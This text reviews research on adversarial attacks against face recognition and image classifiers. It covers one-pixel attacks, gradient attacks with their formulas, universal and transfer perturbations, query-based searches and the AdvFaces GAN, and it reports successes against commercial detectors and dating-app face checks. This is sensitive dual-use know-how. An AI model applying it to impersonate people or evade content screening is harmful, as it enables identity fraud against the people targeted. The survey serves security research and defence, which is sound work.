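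JPEG compression is another obstacle to a one-pixel attack. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. A lone bright pixel depends heavily on fine patterns, so compression tends to weaken it and leave faint traces around it. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) found that JPEG hindered its attacks "to a certain extent" and that PNG, which preserves every value exactly, did not. The paper gives no figure for the difference, and all its own pictures were saved as PNG.

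### What happened with commercial services

Li and colleagues attacked services from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft that screen uploaded pictures for banned content. They write that changing one pixel is usually not enough to fool a classifier when the image is high-resolution. Their "single-pixel attack" therefore keeps altering more pixels, sometimes hundreds.

The tests closest to face recognition involved detectors that flag pictures of politicians. Li and colleagues resized the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and altered only the face. One of their methods tries 50 pixels separately, changes the 10 that most reduce the detector's score, and repeats. It got 60% of the pictures past Baidu's detector and 46% past Alibaba's. The pictures that got past Baidu's detector had 54 altered pixels on average, and one shown in the paper had 10. The samples were small because the two detectors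 had recognised only 45 and 49 of the 100 original pictures.

A single altered pixel may occasionally have been enough to fool a detector. The fastest success against Alibaba's politician detector took four queries. In the published procedure, each of the first 50 queries tests a picture with one altered pixel, and the search stops as soon as a picture passes. If the program followed this procedure, changing one pixel made the detector miss a politician at least once. Li and colleagues do not point this out. For another detector, they give 10 as the smallest number of altered pixels, which doesn't fit with stopping early, so the program they ran may have differed from the published procedure.

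Dong and colleagues tried their whole-image attack on Tencent's face verification service, using ten pairs of photographs. Impersonation required an average squared change of 2,540 millionths, which is 65 times what the same method needed against ArcFace with the same number of queries, and about 32 times the most that changing one pixel can produce in a 112 by 112 crop. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between the service and ArcFace came from the service's image preparation and how much from its network or threshold. But it suggests that results on a bare network understate how much an attacker must change an image to fool a complete service.

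### Thresholds and neighbouring classes

An object classifier fails if any nearby wrong class scores highest, and Su and colleagues found some classes much easier to reach than others. *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (2020) interprets this as a sign that some classes are more robust because their boundaries are less likely to overlap. Face verification has no neighbouring classes, so a dodge has to lower a genuine pair's score to the threshold, and an impersonation has to match one particular person.

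The results from Dong and colleagues allow a partial test of this explanation. In their identification experiments, the system compared each photograph with a gallery of 500 people, and a dodge succeeded if the system ranked anyone else as the best match. If close neighbours made a system much easier to fool, dodging should have taken far less change here than in verification. It took the same amount for ArcFace, about a quarter less for SphereFace and about a third less for CosFace. The two tasks used different sets of photographs, so small differences may mean little.

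Having to match one particular person does not always make an attack much harder. In verification, impersonation required less change than dodging on all three networks, although Deb and colleagues found the opposite with attacks transferred from another model. Impersonation required about two to three times as much change in identification as in verification, probably because the altered image had to resemble the target more than it resembled the original person's gallery photograph.

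A wide gap between scores can therefore exist even when the distance between images is very small. The decision rule may still make a one-pixel attack harder, but the wide gap does not protect a network that can be fooled by changing each pixel value by about 1.

### Training on varied photographs

Developers train face networks on many photographs of each person in different light and poses, so the networks learn to ignore differences that do not affect identity. It seems plausible that they also learn to ignore a stray bright pixel.

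There is little evidence that training on varied photographs protects face recognition against one-pixel attacks. ArcFace had an average of about 68 training photographs per person. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, also taken under varied conditions, yet classifiers trained on it are still vulnerable to one-pixel attacks. Training on varied faces also did not protect ArcFace, CosFace or SphereFace against small changes spread over the image, though it could still help against changes to isolated pixels. None of these studies tested this by training two versions of the same face network, one on more varied photographs than the other, and attacking both one pixel at a time.

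### When a weak search looks like robustness

A failed attack can mean that no harmful pixel exists, or that the search missed it. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a search can miss. It compares differential evolution, the method Su and colleagues used, with a search that examines the network's internal calculations. This second search runs the network on a picture and records the comparisons the network makes, such as which of two intermediate numbers is larger. A constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then works out how to change the pixel to reverse one of those comparisons. The process repeats with the new picture until the label changes or time runs out.

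Both methods had 900 seconds for each of the same 100 CIFAR-10 pictures on five classifiers.

| Classifier | Labels changed by differential evolution | Labels changed by the solver-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 4 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 8 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 9 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| ResNet18 | 21 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| VGG16 | 33 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
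| All five | 75 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

In 236 cases only the solver-based search succeeded, and in 11 only differential evolution did. Differential evolution stopped making progress well before the time limit, and Hong and colleagues conclude that it failed because it had stalled or used up its allotted queries, not because the remaining pictures were robust. It seems to have been set up reasonably well, at least for VGG16, where its 33% success rate is close to the 31.4% that Su and colleagues reported on clean images. Choosing a good pixel was not enough by itself. The label changed only 1% to 5% of the time when Hong and colleagues gave random values to a pixel that their method had selected on the two-layer transformer.

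The comparison is uneven because the solver-based search needs full knowledge of the network, while differential evolution uses only its output. Hong and colleagues also kept pictures that the classifiers had already mislabelled, and counted any change of label as a success. But their search was more restricted than an ordinary one-pixel attack, since it could change only one of the pixel's three colour values.

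Alparslan and colleagues failed to fool a face classifier, but they searched far less thoroughly than either method, so their result is weak evidence of what the best pixel could do. The success rates of Hong and colleagues cannot be applied to faces either, because they come from small pictures, where each pixel matters more. Morshed and colleagues also consider low-resolution images and shallow networks more vulnerable, and criticise the field for relying on toy benchmarks.

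The one-pixel attack can be effective against classifiers of small pictures. Against commercial detectors of politicians, changing one pixel was usually not enough, with a possible exception. For face recognition systems that compare embeddings, the claim that one pixel has little effect is an inference from the arithmetic and from whole-image attacks. That claim is probably right when an ordinary photograph is resized and compressed, but it is less certain when the attacker knows the network and can alter the finished crop.

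Researchers could largely settle that last case by brute force. Under the linear estimate, a pixel has its greatest effect when its red, green and blue values are each at their minimum or maximum, so there are only eight colours to try. Testing all eight on every pixel of a 112 by 112 crop would take 100,352 runs of the network per photograph, almost exactly as many as Dong and colleagues allowed.

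## How is a small change to the whole face computed?

An attacker who has the network can compute how every pixel affects the score at once, rather than testing pixels one at a time. Developers train networks with backpropagation, which works out how each internal parameter affects the error, and the same procedure works for the pixels of an input image. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the score's sensitivity to each of the 37,632 values in a face crop. This list of sensitivities is the gradient of the score. An attacker without the network has to rely on a surrogate network's gradient or on many queries.

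### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same amount, choosing whichever direction helps the attacker. Ian Goodfellow's group designed it for classifiers, where it raises the error on the correct class. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the version for open systems, which changes the distance between the altered photograph's embedding and the stored one.

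Written with the similarity score *s*, the two attacks are:

dodging: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x, r))

impersonation: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇s(x, t))

Here x is the attacker's photograph, r is the attacker's own enrolled image, and t is the target's enrolled image. The gradient ∇s contains the sensitivity of s to each pixel, the sign function reduces each sensitivity to +1 or −1, and ε is the L∞ limit. If the attacker doesn't have an enrolled image, another photograph of the same person should work, because the embeddings of the two photographs lie close together.

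In an invented example, an image has three grey pixels with values 100, 60 and 40. A very simple network turns them into an embedding of two numbers. The first is pixel 1 minus pixel 2 plus pixel 3, and the second is pixel 1 minus pixel 3, so the embedding is (80, 60). The enrolled embedding is (1, 0), so the similarity score is 80/100, or 0.80. To dodge with ε = 8, the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the score, which is opposite to the sign of its sensitivity.

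| Pixel | Value | Sensitivity | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −0.0012 | +8 | 108 |
| 2 | 60 | −0.0036 | +8 | 68 |
| 3 | 40 | +0.0084 | −8 | 32 |

The new embedding is (72, 76) and the score falls to 0.69. Multiplying each sensitivity by its change and adding the results predicts a fall of 0.106, and the actual fall is 0.112. An impersonator, who wants a higher score, could reverse the direction of all three changes and raise it to 0.89. Brightening all three pixels by 8 would also raise the score, to 0.83, so a dodging attacker who ignored the gradient could raise the score instead of lowering it.

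Pixel 1 matters only a seventh as much as pixel 3, but the attack changes both by the same amount. This is the best choice under an L∞ limit, which caps each pixel's change separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another. An L2 limit caps the combined size of the changes, so the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to its sensitivity.

### Many small steps

Sensitivities shift as the image changes. In the example, the sensitivity of pixel 1 goes from −0.0012 to +0.0003 after the step, so the attacker should now darken that pixel slightly instead of brightening it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient before each one:

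xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇s(xₜ, r)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The clip function, which is the "projection" in the name, returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit. PGD starts from a random point within the limit, whereas the otherwise identical basic iterative method starts from the photograph itself. The random start matters if the attacker has no second photograph and tries to push an image away from its own embedding. Without it, the score begins at exactly 1, its maximum, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

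Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, measured how little change these attacks need. They attacked 15 face networks using the standard LFW pairs and, for each pair, searched for the smallest L∞ limit at which the attack worked. They used the basic iterative method because PGD performed about as well. The table gives the median limit for six of the networks, on a 0 to 255 scale. The first three are publicly available models, and Yang and colleagues trained the others.

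| Network | Dodging, one step | Dodging, many steps | Impersonation, one step | Impersonation, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet | 1.75 | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.31 |
| ArcFace | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 2.02 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | 2.64 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| IResNet50 with CosFace training | 2.45 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 1.09 |

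With many steps, a change of less than 2 brightness levels per pixel was enough for the attack to succeed on at least half the pairs for each of the 15 networks. FGSM needed a change 9% to 66% larger. An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so a real attacker would have to round some of these changes.

Yang and colleagues also adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change by L2 size. The original uses a classifier's outputs, so they replaced that part with the distance D between the two embeddings. For dodging, their version minimises

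‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(τ − D, 0)

where τ is the distance at which the system stops declaring a match and c balances the two terms. The second term drops to zero once the distance passes τ, and from then on the attack can only gain by shrinking the change. It needed the smallest L2 changes of all the methods tested.

Impersonation took less change than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, as it did in the verification tests by Dong and colleagues. Attacks that have to transfer, such as the one by Deb and colleagues, show the reverse, probably because an attacker using a surrogate knows only roughly which direction leads to the target. Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging, but that can only apply to their own transfer tests.

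### One pattern for many photographs

FGSM and PGD compute a new pattern for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. Vakhshiteh and colleagues give the definition that Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's group introduced for classifiers in 2017. A pattern n is universal if

P(F(x + n) ≠ F(x)) ≥ q, with ‖n‖ ≤ ε

where F is the classifier's answer and q is the share of images that the pattern has to fool. To compute the pattern, the attacker goes through a set of training images and pushes each in turn to the edge of its class. The attacker adds these pushes together, and after each one shrinks the total back to the limit. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), about 2,000 training images are enough for a pattern that fools a classifier at least half the time.

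Tong and colleagues tested shared patterns on face classifiers that choose from a fixed list of 100 people. Their method improves the pattern for whichever photograph in a batch it currently works least well on. With a limit of 8, a pattern made for one photograph succeeded 94–100% of the time, depending on the network. The success rate was 80–100% when five people's photographs shared a pattern, 24–80% for ten people and 3–21% for twenty.

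Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, got much better results by making one pattern per person. They intend it to protect privacy. Someone computes the pattern once from at most ten photographs and adds it to every later picture. The method treats the weighted averages of the person's embeddings as that person's region, then uses repeated gradient steps to push the altered photographs as far from it as possible. They computed the patterns on one network and tested them on others, using new photographs of 500 people and a gallery with 10,000 strangers.

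Patterns made for each person, computed on one ArcFace-trained network and tested on another, kept the system from ranking the right person first in 86.5% of searches, compared with 60.5% for a single pattern used on everybody. The gap was smaller on a second set of photographs, of celebrities, at 69.9% against 57.2%. Against one of the six target networks, the common pattern did slightly better than the personal ones (58.8% against 57.5%).

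The tests differ in several ways, although the 60.5% success rate of Zhong and Deng's common pattern and the collapse Tong and colleagues saw with only twenty people seem to conflict. Zhong and Deng computed their pattern from thousands of photographs, and their attack succeeded if any of 10,000 strangers ranked above the right person. Tong and colleagues' classifiers had only 99 possible wrong answers. Their method also concentrates on the hardest photograph, so it may fail on easier ones when it can't find a pattern that works on them all.

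In universal impersonation, a single pattern has to bring different photographs of the attacker close to one target. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020), the success rate fell and the pattern became easier to see as more photographs had to share it.

### Why a perturbation fits its surrogate too closely

An attacker without the target network can run the same computation on a substitute network, called a surrogate, but the resulting change often fails against the target. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a basic iterative attack computed on MobileFace, a small face network, achieved impersonation in 7.5% of attempts against FaceNet and 5.3% against IR152, a much larger network. The attack could change each pixel by up to 10, several times what an attacker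 with full access to the target needs.

The gradient is computed from one network, the surrogate. Some of the weaknesses it reveals are common to all face networks and some are peculiar to the surrogate. Each further step can fit the pattern more closely to the surrogate's own weaknesses, making it less likely to work on another network. Yang and colleagues found that face networks differed in which parts of a face they relied on most, whereas image classifiers generally rely on similar parts of a picture. A pattern aimed at the region the surrogate relied on most could therefore miss the one the target relied on.

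A pattern can also fit the surrogate's image preparation too closely. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the target's own ArcFace network but changed the face detector, which determines the crop. One of their dodging attacks worked every time when the attacker and target used the same detector. Its success rate fell to 22% when one used MediaPipe and the other OpenCV, but was 95% when the two were swapped. MTCNN and RetinaFace were almost interchangeable, at 99%. The resizing method had little effect. Averaging the attack over several detectors and resizing methods improved transfer by up to 27%.

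Researchers have several general ways to make a perturbation depend less on the surrogate. Momentum adds a running total of past gradients to each new one, so that a direction has to help repeatedly before it dominates. Attackers can also resize and pad the image at random before each step, because a perturbation that still works after these changes is less likely to depend on details of the surrogate. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, random resizing alone raised the success rate against FaceNet from 7.5% to 32.9%. An attacker can also compute one perturbation against several networks at once.

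### Hiding the landmarks

Yang and colleagues devised a remedy specific to faces, called landmark-guided cutout. Before computing each gradient, the program blacks out small squares centred on randomly chosen landmarks, such as points around the eyes and nose. This forces the surrogate to rely on the rest of the face, so the gradient can be used to disturb those areas too. The squares move at every step, so the final pattern covers many regions. The squares do not appear in the attacker's finished image.

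The method combined with momentum transferred better than FGSM, the basic iterative method or momentum alone, for both dodging and impersonation. Hiding landmarks also worked better than hiding the same total area at random places. This supports the idea that face networks rely heavily on a few regions, which differ between networks.

### Varying the surrogate

Zhou and colleagues vary the surrogate network in two stages. In the first, they train two copies of it on a large collection of faces, one starting from the published parameters and the other from random numbers. They save both copies at intervals during training and compute the perturbation against all the saved versions together. These versions share a design but have learned the task to different degrees and in different ways, so a change that fools them all is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

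The second stage makes these versions harder to fool. At each step, the program adjusts the numbers passing through their inner layers in the direction that hinders the attack, so the perturbation has to work despite these adjustments.

The table gives impersonation rates on LFW for attacks computed with MobileFace, at thresholds set for a false accept rate of 0.1%. LGV, an earlier method, also collects extra versions of the surrogate, but only by training the published one further.

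| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| LGV | 4.8% | 19.6% | 15.7% |
| First stage: varied versions | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| Both stages | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

When Zhou and colleagues left out the versions saved partway through training and used only the published model and the two fully trained copies, the first stage's success rate against FaceNet dropped from 67.9% to 33.6%. The full method averaged 59.0% against four networks hardened by adversarial training, compared with 5.2% for the surrogate alone.

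Part of the improvement comes from greater effort. The attacker needs a large face collection and must train the network twice and run every saved version at every step, whereas random resizing needs only the one published model. The choice of target also matters a great deal, since even the basic attack succeeded against IRSE50 73.4% of the time.

### Which features of the target matter

Yang and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than the loss function, the formula that training minimises. Their measurements support this, but less strongly than the conclusion suggests. Across seven networks with different architectures and the same softmax loss, the median change needed for dodging with many steps ranged from 1.17 to 1.66, a difference of 42%. Across five networks with the same IResNet50 architecture and different losses, it ranged from 1.41 to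 1.78, a difference of 26%. For impersonation, the differences were 83% across architectures and 53% across losses.

Larger networks were generally harder to fool than light ones built for phones, but there were exceptions. For example, one of the large IResNet50 networks took slightly less change to fool than the light MobileFace, for both dodging and impersonation. Accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. All 15 networks classified between 98.2% and 99.7% of the LFW pairs correctly, and training methods known for high accuracy, such as ArcFace and CosFace, did not consistently make a network more robust. Even the most robust network could be fooled by changes too small to see.

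In the transfer tests, attacks worked best between networks of the same family and between networks trained with similar losses. Attacks transferred easily to lightweight networks. The IResNet50 networks were the best surrogates, possibly because many other designs build on the same kind of unit. Attacks transferred least well to or from FaceNet, which has a different architecture and loss.

Tong and colleagues found that knowing a fixed-list classifier's architecture helped an attacker far more than knowing its training data. The gains were large and consistent for patterns confined to stickers or glasses, but mixed for whole-face changes. PGD dodged the VGGFace classifier 40% of the time with neither piece of knowledge, 51% with the training data and 93% with the architecture. Against one ArcFace network, knowing the architecture lowered the rate from 87% to 81%, possibly because an attacker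 who didn't know the architecture used four different networks as surrogates, while one who did used a single copy.

The same study reports that open systems are more vulnerable than fixed-list classifiers. But when the attacker had no knowledge of the target, PGD succeeded less often against open systems, at 26% versus 40% for VGGFace and 55% versus 83% for FaceNet. The general conclusion again rests on the results for stickers, glasses and face coverings.

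### Searching with yes-or-no answers

An attacker with no useful surrogate can still send images to the system and observe its decisions. The attacker learns nothing from small changes to an ordinary photograph, because the decision stays the same until the score crosses the threshold. The evolutionary search of Dong and colleagues therefore starts from an image that already produces the wrong decision, moves it toward the original photograph, and keeps only the steps that preserve the wrong decision.

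Each step combines a random change with a small pull towards the original photograph. Without the pull, a search over 37,632 values would hardly ever move. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the line back to the original, and a step at right angles increases the distance. Dong and colleagues proved that, without the pull, the chance of getting closer shrinks at least as fast as the square of the number of dimensions grows.

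The program pulls harder if more than a fifth of recent steps succeeded, and more gently if fewer did. It also records which parts of the image changed in successful steps, and changes those parts more often and by larger amounts. To reduce the number of possibilities, it works on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points, changes about a twentieth of the grid's values at a time, and enlarges the result to fit the photograph.

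The table shows how much change remained in verification against ArcFace. Each figure is the root-mean-square change per value, on a scale of 0 to 255, calculated from the average squared differences that Dong and colleagues report. The boundary attack is an older method that moves randomly along the boundary between the two decisions.

| Queries per image | Evolutionary search, dodging | Evolutionary search, impersonation | Boundary attack, dodging |
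|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 39.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The evolutionary search gains most of its advantage in the first 10,000 queries, and the older method nearly catches up by 100,000. By then, an attacker without access to the network does nearly as well as one with it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the adapted Carlini and Wagner attack, with full access to an ArcFace network, needed a median change of 0.79 for dodging and 0.64 for impersonation. The two studies used different sets of pairs and different kinds of average, so the comparison is rough.

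Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*, pointed out that this search wastes queries on the background, which hardly affects the score. They fit a three-dimensional model to the face and search on a flat map of its surface, so that every change lands on the face. The nose is always in the same place on this map, so a pattern found for one photograph lines up with the next face and can be reused, even if the head is turned.

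Byun and colleagues counted the queries needed to shrink the perturbation to an L2 size of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is about 2.6 levels per value on the scale of 0 to 255. For dodging an ArcFace network on LFW, the evolutionary search needed 6,445 queries on average. Restricting it to the face reduced this to 4,697, and reusing old patterns reduced it to 4,275. For impersonation, the number fell from 7,323 to 6,277, and the whole reduction came from restricting the search. Old patterns are little use here because they were made for different targets. The face model helped most early on. After 1,000 queries, the dodging perturbation was less than half as large as without it, but after 10,000 it was only 17% smaller.

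### One batch of questions instead of a chain

All these searches are adaptive, since each image depends on the answer to the previous one. A service can defend against them by limiting the number of attempts or looking for a long series of nearly identical pictures. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) replaces this sequence with a fixed batch of 100 comparisons that the attacker can request all at once. The method needs similarity scores, so it doesn't work if the service only returns whether two faces match.

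Kim and colleagues' attack creates a new, artificial face that looks like another person but matches the target, rather than slightly changing an existing photo. They first generate 100 faces that share a visible attribute, such as being male. They found that blending the embeddings of such faces generally gives another embedding with the same attribute. To impersonate a woman with a male face, the attacker looks for the blend closest to her embedding, and a separate network turns that blend into a picture.

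A blend of 100 faces can come close to a random embedding. If an embedding has d numbers and the attacker blends k independent faces, the cosine between a random embedding and its closest blend is about √(k/d). With k = 100 and d = 512, that is 0.44, well above the ArcFace threshold of 0.28.

The attacker can't see the target system's embeddings, but can have it compare the woman's photograph with each of the 100 faces. After correcting the scores for the faces' resemblance to one another, the attacker knows how much of each face the blend should contain, and makes the blend with a different face network. This works because the same mixture of the same faces tends to correspond to a similar face across well-trained networks.

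In the main test against Amazon's face comparison service, between 67% and 94% of attempts succeeded at the default threshold of 0.8, depending on the photographs, the attribute and the image generator. An attempt counted as a success only if the new face matched the target and showed the chosen attribute. At 0.99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest success rate was 13.7% in the main test and 41% on a separate set of celebrity portraits. Kim and colleagues also made such faces from their own selfies and used them as profile pictures on dating apps, and the apps' live face checks accepted them.

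The figure of 100 comparisons excludes those needed for the correction, which requires comparing the 100 faces with one another. That adds 4,950 comparisons if the order of each pair doesn't matter. A first attack therefore takes about as many comparisons as the searches by Byun and colleagues, though the attacker can collect most of them in advance and reuse them for every later target. Skipping the correction lowered the best success rate at the default threshold from 94% to 69%.

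## How does a GAN make a mask that is added to a photograph?

PGD and the evolutionary search start again with every photograph. An attacker can instead do most of the computation beforehand by training a generator network on hundreds of thousands of faces. The trained generator produces a perturbation for any new face in about a hundredth of a second. AdvFaces, the attack by Deb and colleagues, is the main example in face recognition. Its generator outputs an additive mask, a grid of positive and negative numbers that the attacker adds to the photograph's pixel values.

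### Two networks trained against each other

AdvFaces is a modified generative adversarial network (GAN). Ian Goodfellow's group introduced GANs in 2014 to make realistic pictures. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator takes either a real photograph or a picture from the generator and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

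A single number measures how the contest stands:

V = mean of log D(x) + mean of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real picture, z is a list of random numbers and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from it. D is the discriminator's output, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real pictures 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33, and its maximum is 0. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives its pictures 0.6, V falls to −1.02. Training the discriminator further raises V again, and the two continue to alternate.

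The generator gets no real pictures as input. It improves through backpropagation, which first calculates how each pixel of a generated picture affects D, and then how each of the generator's parameters affects those pixels. In theory, if both networks are flexible enough, training ends when the generated pictures are as varied and realistic as the real ones. The discriminator's best output is then 0.5 for every picture, and V is −1.39.

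### Why earlier GAN attacks needed a list of classes

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, turned this contest into an attack on image classifiers, which they named AdvGAN. Their generator starts from an existing picture instead of random numbers and returns a perturbation. The program adds the perturbation to the picture, and the discriminator compares the result with real pictures. The classifier under attack also takes part in the training, through an extra term in the generator's loss:

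L_adv = mean of ℓ(x + G(x), t)

A loss is a number that training is meant to lower. Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and ℓ is the classifier's error when t counts as the right answer. Lowering this term raises the classifier's confidence that the altered picture belongs to class t.

An open face recognition system has no output for the target t. An attacker could train a private classifier with a list of people, but the list would have to include every target, and adding someone would mean retraining both the classifier and the generator. AdvGAN's discriminator has a similar limitation, since Xiao and colleagues train it on real pictures from the same class as the original. This is much harder with a handful of photographs of one person than with thousands of pictures of the digit 7.

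Deb and colleagues avoid both problems by using embeddings. Their generator's loss depends on the similarity score between two faces, so it doesn't need a list of people. *AdvFaceGAN*, a paper on a later attack, treats AdvGAN as the representative additive-mask method for object classifiers and AdvFaces as a representative one for faces.

### The three networks in AdvFaces

The generator receives an aligned face of 160 by 160 pixels. It condenses the face to a grid of 40 by 40 points, each described by 256 numbers. It then processes that grid, enlarges it again and outputs a mask with three numbers between −1 and 1 for each pixel, one per colour. Different faces produce different masks. For impersonation, the generator receives the target's photograph together with the attacker's.

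Deb and colleagues chose a mask because they wanted the result to stay close to the original photograph. The generator can leave a pixel unchanged by setting the mask to zero there, whereas a generator that drew a whole face would have to learn to reproduce the attacker's skin, hair and background before it could fool a face recognition system.

The discriminator compares original photographs with altered ones. It scores overlapping patches rather than giving the whole image a single score. The layer sizes in the paper imply a 5 by 5 grid of scores, each for a patch up to 94 pixels wide, so a local blemish can lower the score for its own part of the face.

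The face matcher, FaceNet, supplies the similarity score, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. It has the same role as the surrogate in a gradient attack, but its gradient changes the generator's parameters instead of the photograph.

### What the training rewards and penalises

Deb and colleagues combine three losses. The GAN loss is V with the altered photograph in place of a generated picture:

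L_GAN = mean of log D(x) + mean of log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

The identity loss uses the similarity score F and takes a different form for each kind of attack:

dodging: L_identity = mean of F(x, x + G(x))

impersonation: L_identity = mean of [1 − F(y, x + G(x))]

Here x is the attacker's photograph and y is a photograph of the target. Lowering the dodging loss moves the altered photograph's embedding away from the original's, and lowering the impersonation loss moves it towards the target's. During training, the program picks a new target at random for each photograph, so the generator learns to impersonate people in general.

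The perturbation loss restrains the size of the mask:

L_perturbation = mean of max(ε, ‖G(x)‖₂)

where ‖G(x)‖₂ is the mask's L2 size and ε is a number the attacker chooses. The total is a weighted sum:

L = L_GAN + λᵢ L_identity + λₚ L_perturbation

Deb and colleagues set λᵢ to 10 and λₚ to 1, because they cared most about fooling the matcher. Training adjusts the generator to lower L and the discriminator to raise it. The discriminator can affect only L_GAN, so the other two terms train only the generator. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023), which later extended the method to fingerprints, gives each network a separate objective, but the networks compete in the same way.

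The step-by-step training procedure in both papers swaps the two identity losses, using the dodging formula for impersonation and the impersonation formula for dodging. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the dodging branch then refers to a target that the program has not selected.

### ε permits a mask but does not force one

The perturbation loss is constant for masks smaller than ε. If ε is 3, masks of size 0, 1 and 3 all give a loss of 3, while a mask of size 4 gives a loss of 4. The loss therefore pushes oversized masks down towards ε but does not affect smaller ones.

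The formula doesn't require the mask's L2 size to be at least ε, although Deb and colleagues write that it must be, and that ε controls the "minimum amount of perturbation allowed". A blank mask satisfies the formula as well as a mask of size 3 does. The formula doesn't set a strict upper limit either, because a larger mask can still be worthwhile if it lowers the identity loss enough. Xiao and colleagues use the term max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) and call c a bound. If c equals ε, the two terms differ only by the constant ε, which has no effect on training.

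The paper also reports that without this constraint the mask becomes blank. This result makes sense, even though the explanation of ε does not. As in PGD without a random start, dodging begins at the maximum score, where a small mask barely lowers it. Suppose a mask of size m lowers the score by m²/10, which the weight of 10 turns into a reduction of m² in the total loss. If ε is 0, the perturbation loss also adds m. A mask of size 0.5 then adds 0.5 to the loss and removes only 0.25, so training pushes the mask back towards zero. The GAN loss pushes the same way, because a blank mask leaves nothing for the discriminator to detect. If ε is 3, a mask of size 3 or less adds nothing to the perturbation loss, and the identity loss can pull the mask away from zero.

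Deb and colleagues set ε to 3 for dodging and 8 for impersonation. Spread evenly over the 76,800 values of a 160 by 160 colour image, these equal changes of about 2.8 and 7.4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search by Dong and colleagues reduced the average change needed to dodge ArcFace to about 1, using 100,000 queries per image.

Deb and colleagues don't report the sizes of the finished masks, but one example allows an estimate. For a photograph of the model Ming Xi, they give an average squared difference of 40.82 between the original and the altered version, which is a typical change of 6.4 levels. If the image had the usual 160 by 160 pixels, the mask's L2 size was about 6.9. They don't say whether the attack was dodging or impersonation. That size would be more than twice ε for a dodging mask and somewhat below ε for an impersonation mask.

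### One training step

In this invented example, the program is training a dodging generator and has reached a photograph of Anna.

1. The generator receives the photograph and returns a mask of L2 size 4.
2. The program adds the mask to the photograph.
3. FaceNet computes the embeddings of the original and the altered photograph, which have a similarity score of 0.70.
4. The discriminator gives the original a probability of 0.8 of being real and the altered photograph 0.3.
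5. The program adds up the generator's losses, traces them back through FaceNet and the discriminator, and adjusts the generator's parameters.
6. It also adjusts the discriminator, so that its output for the original rises above 0.8 and its output for the altered photograph falls below 0.3.

The table shows the generator's losses for Anna's photograph before the step, just after it, and much later in training. It leaves out log D(x), which the generator cannot affect.

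| | Before | After the step | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the mask | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Similarity score | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Discriminator's output for the altered photograph | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| GAN loss, log(1 − D) | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.60 |
| Identity loss × 10 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 1.50 |
| Perturbation loss × 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Total | 10.64 | 9.91 | 3.90 |

The step made the mask larger and easier to detect, but the total still fell, because lowering the score by 0.10 subtracted 1.00 and the other two changes added only 0.27. The weights determine how much more visible the mask can become, for a given gain in the attack's success, before the total rises. Later on, the mask is smaller and works better because the generator has learned which changes matter.

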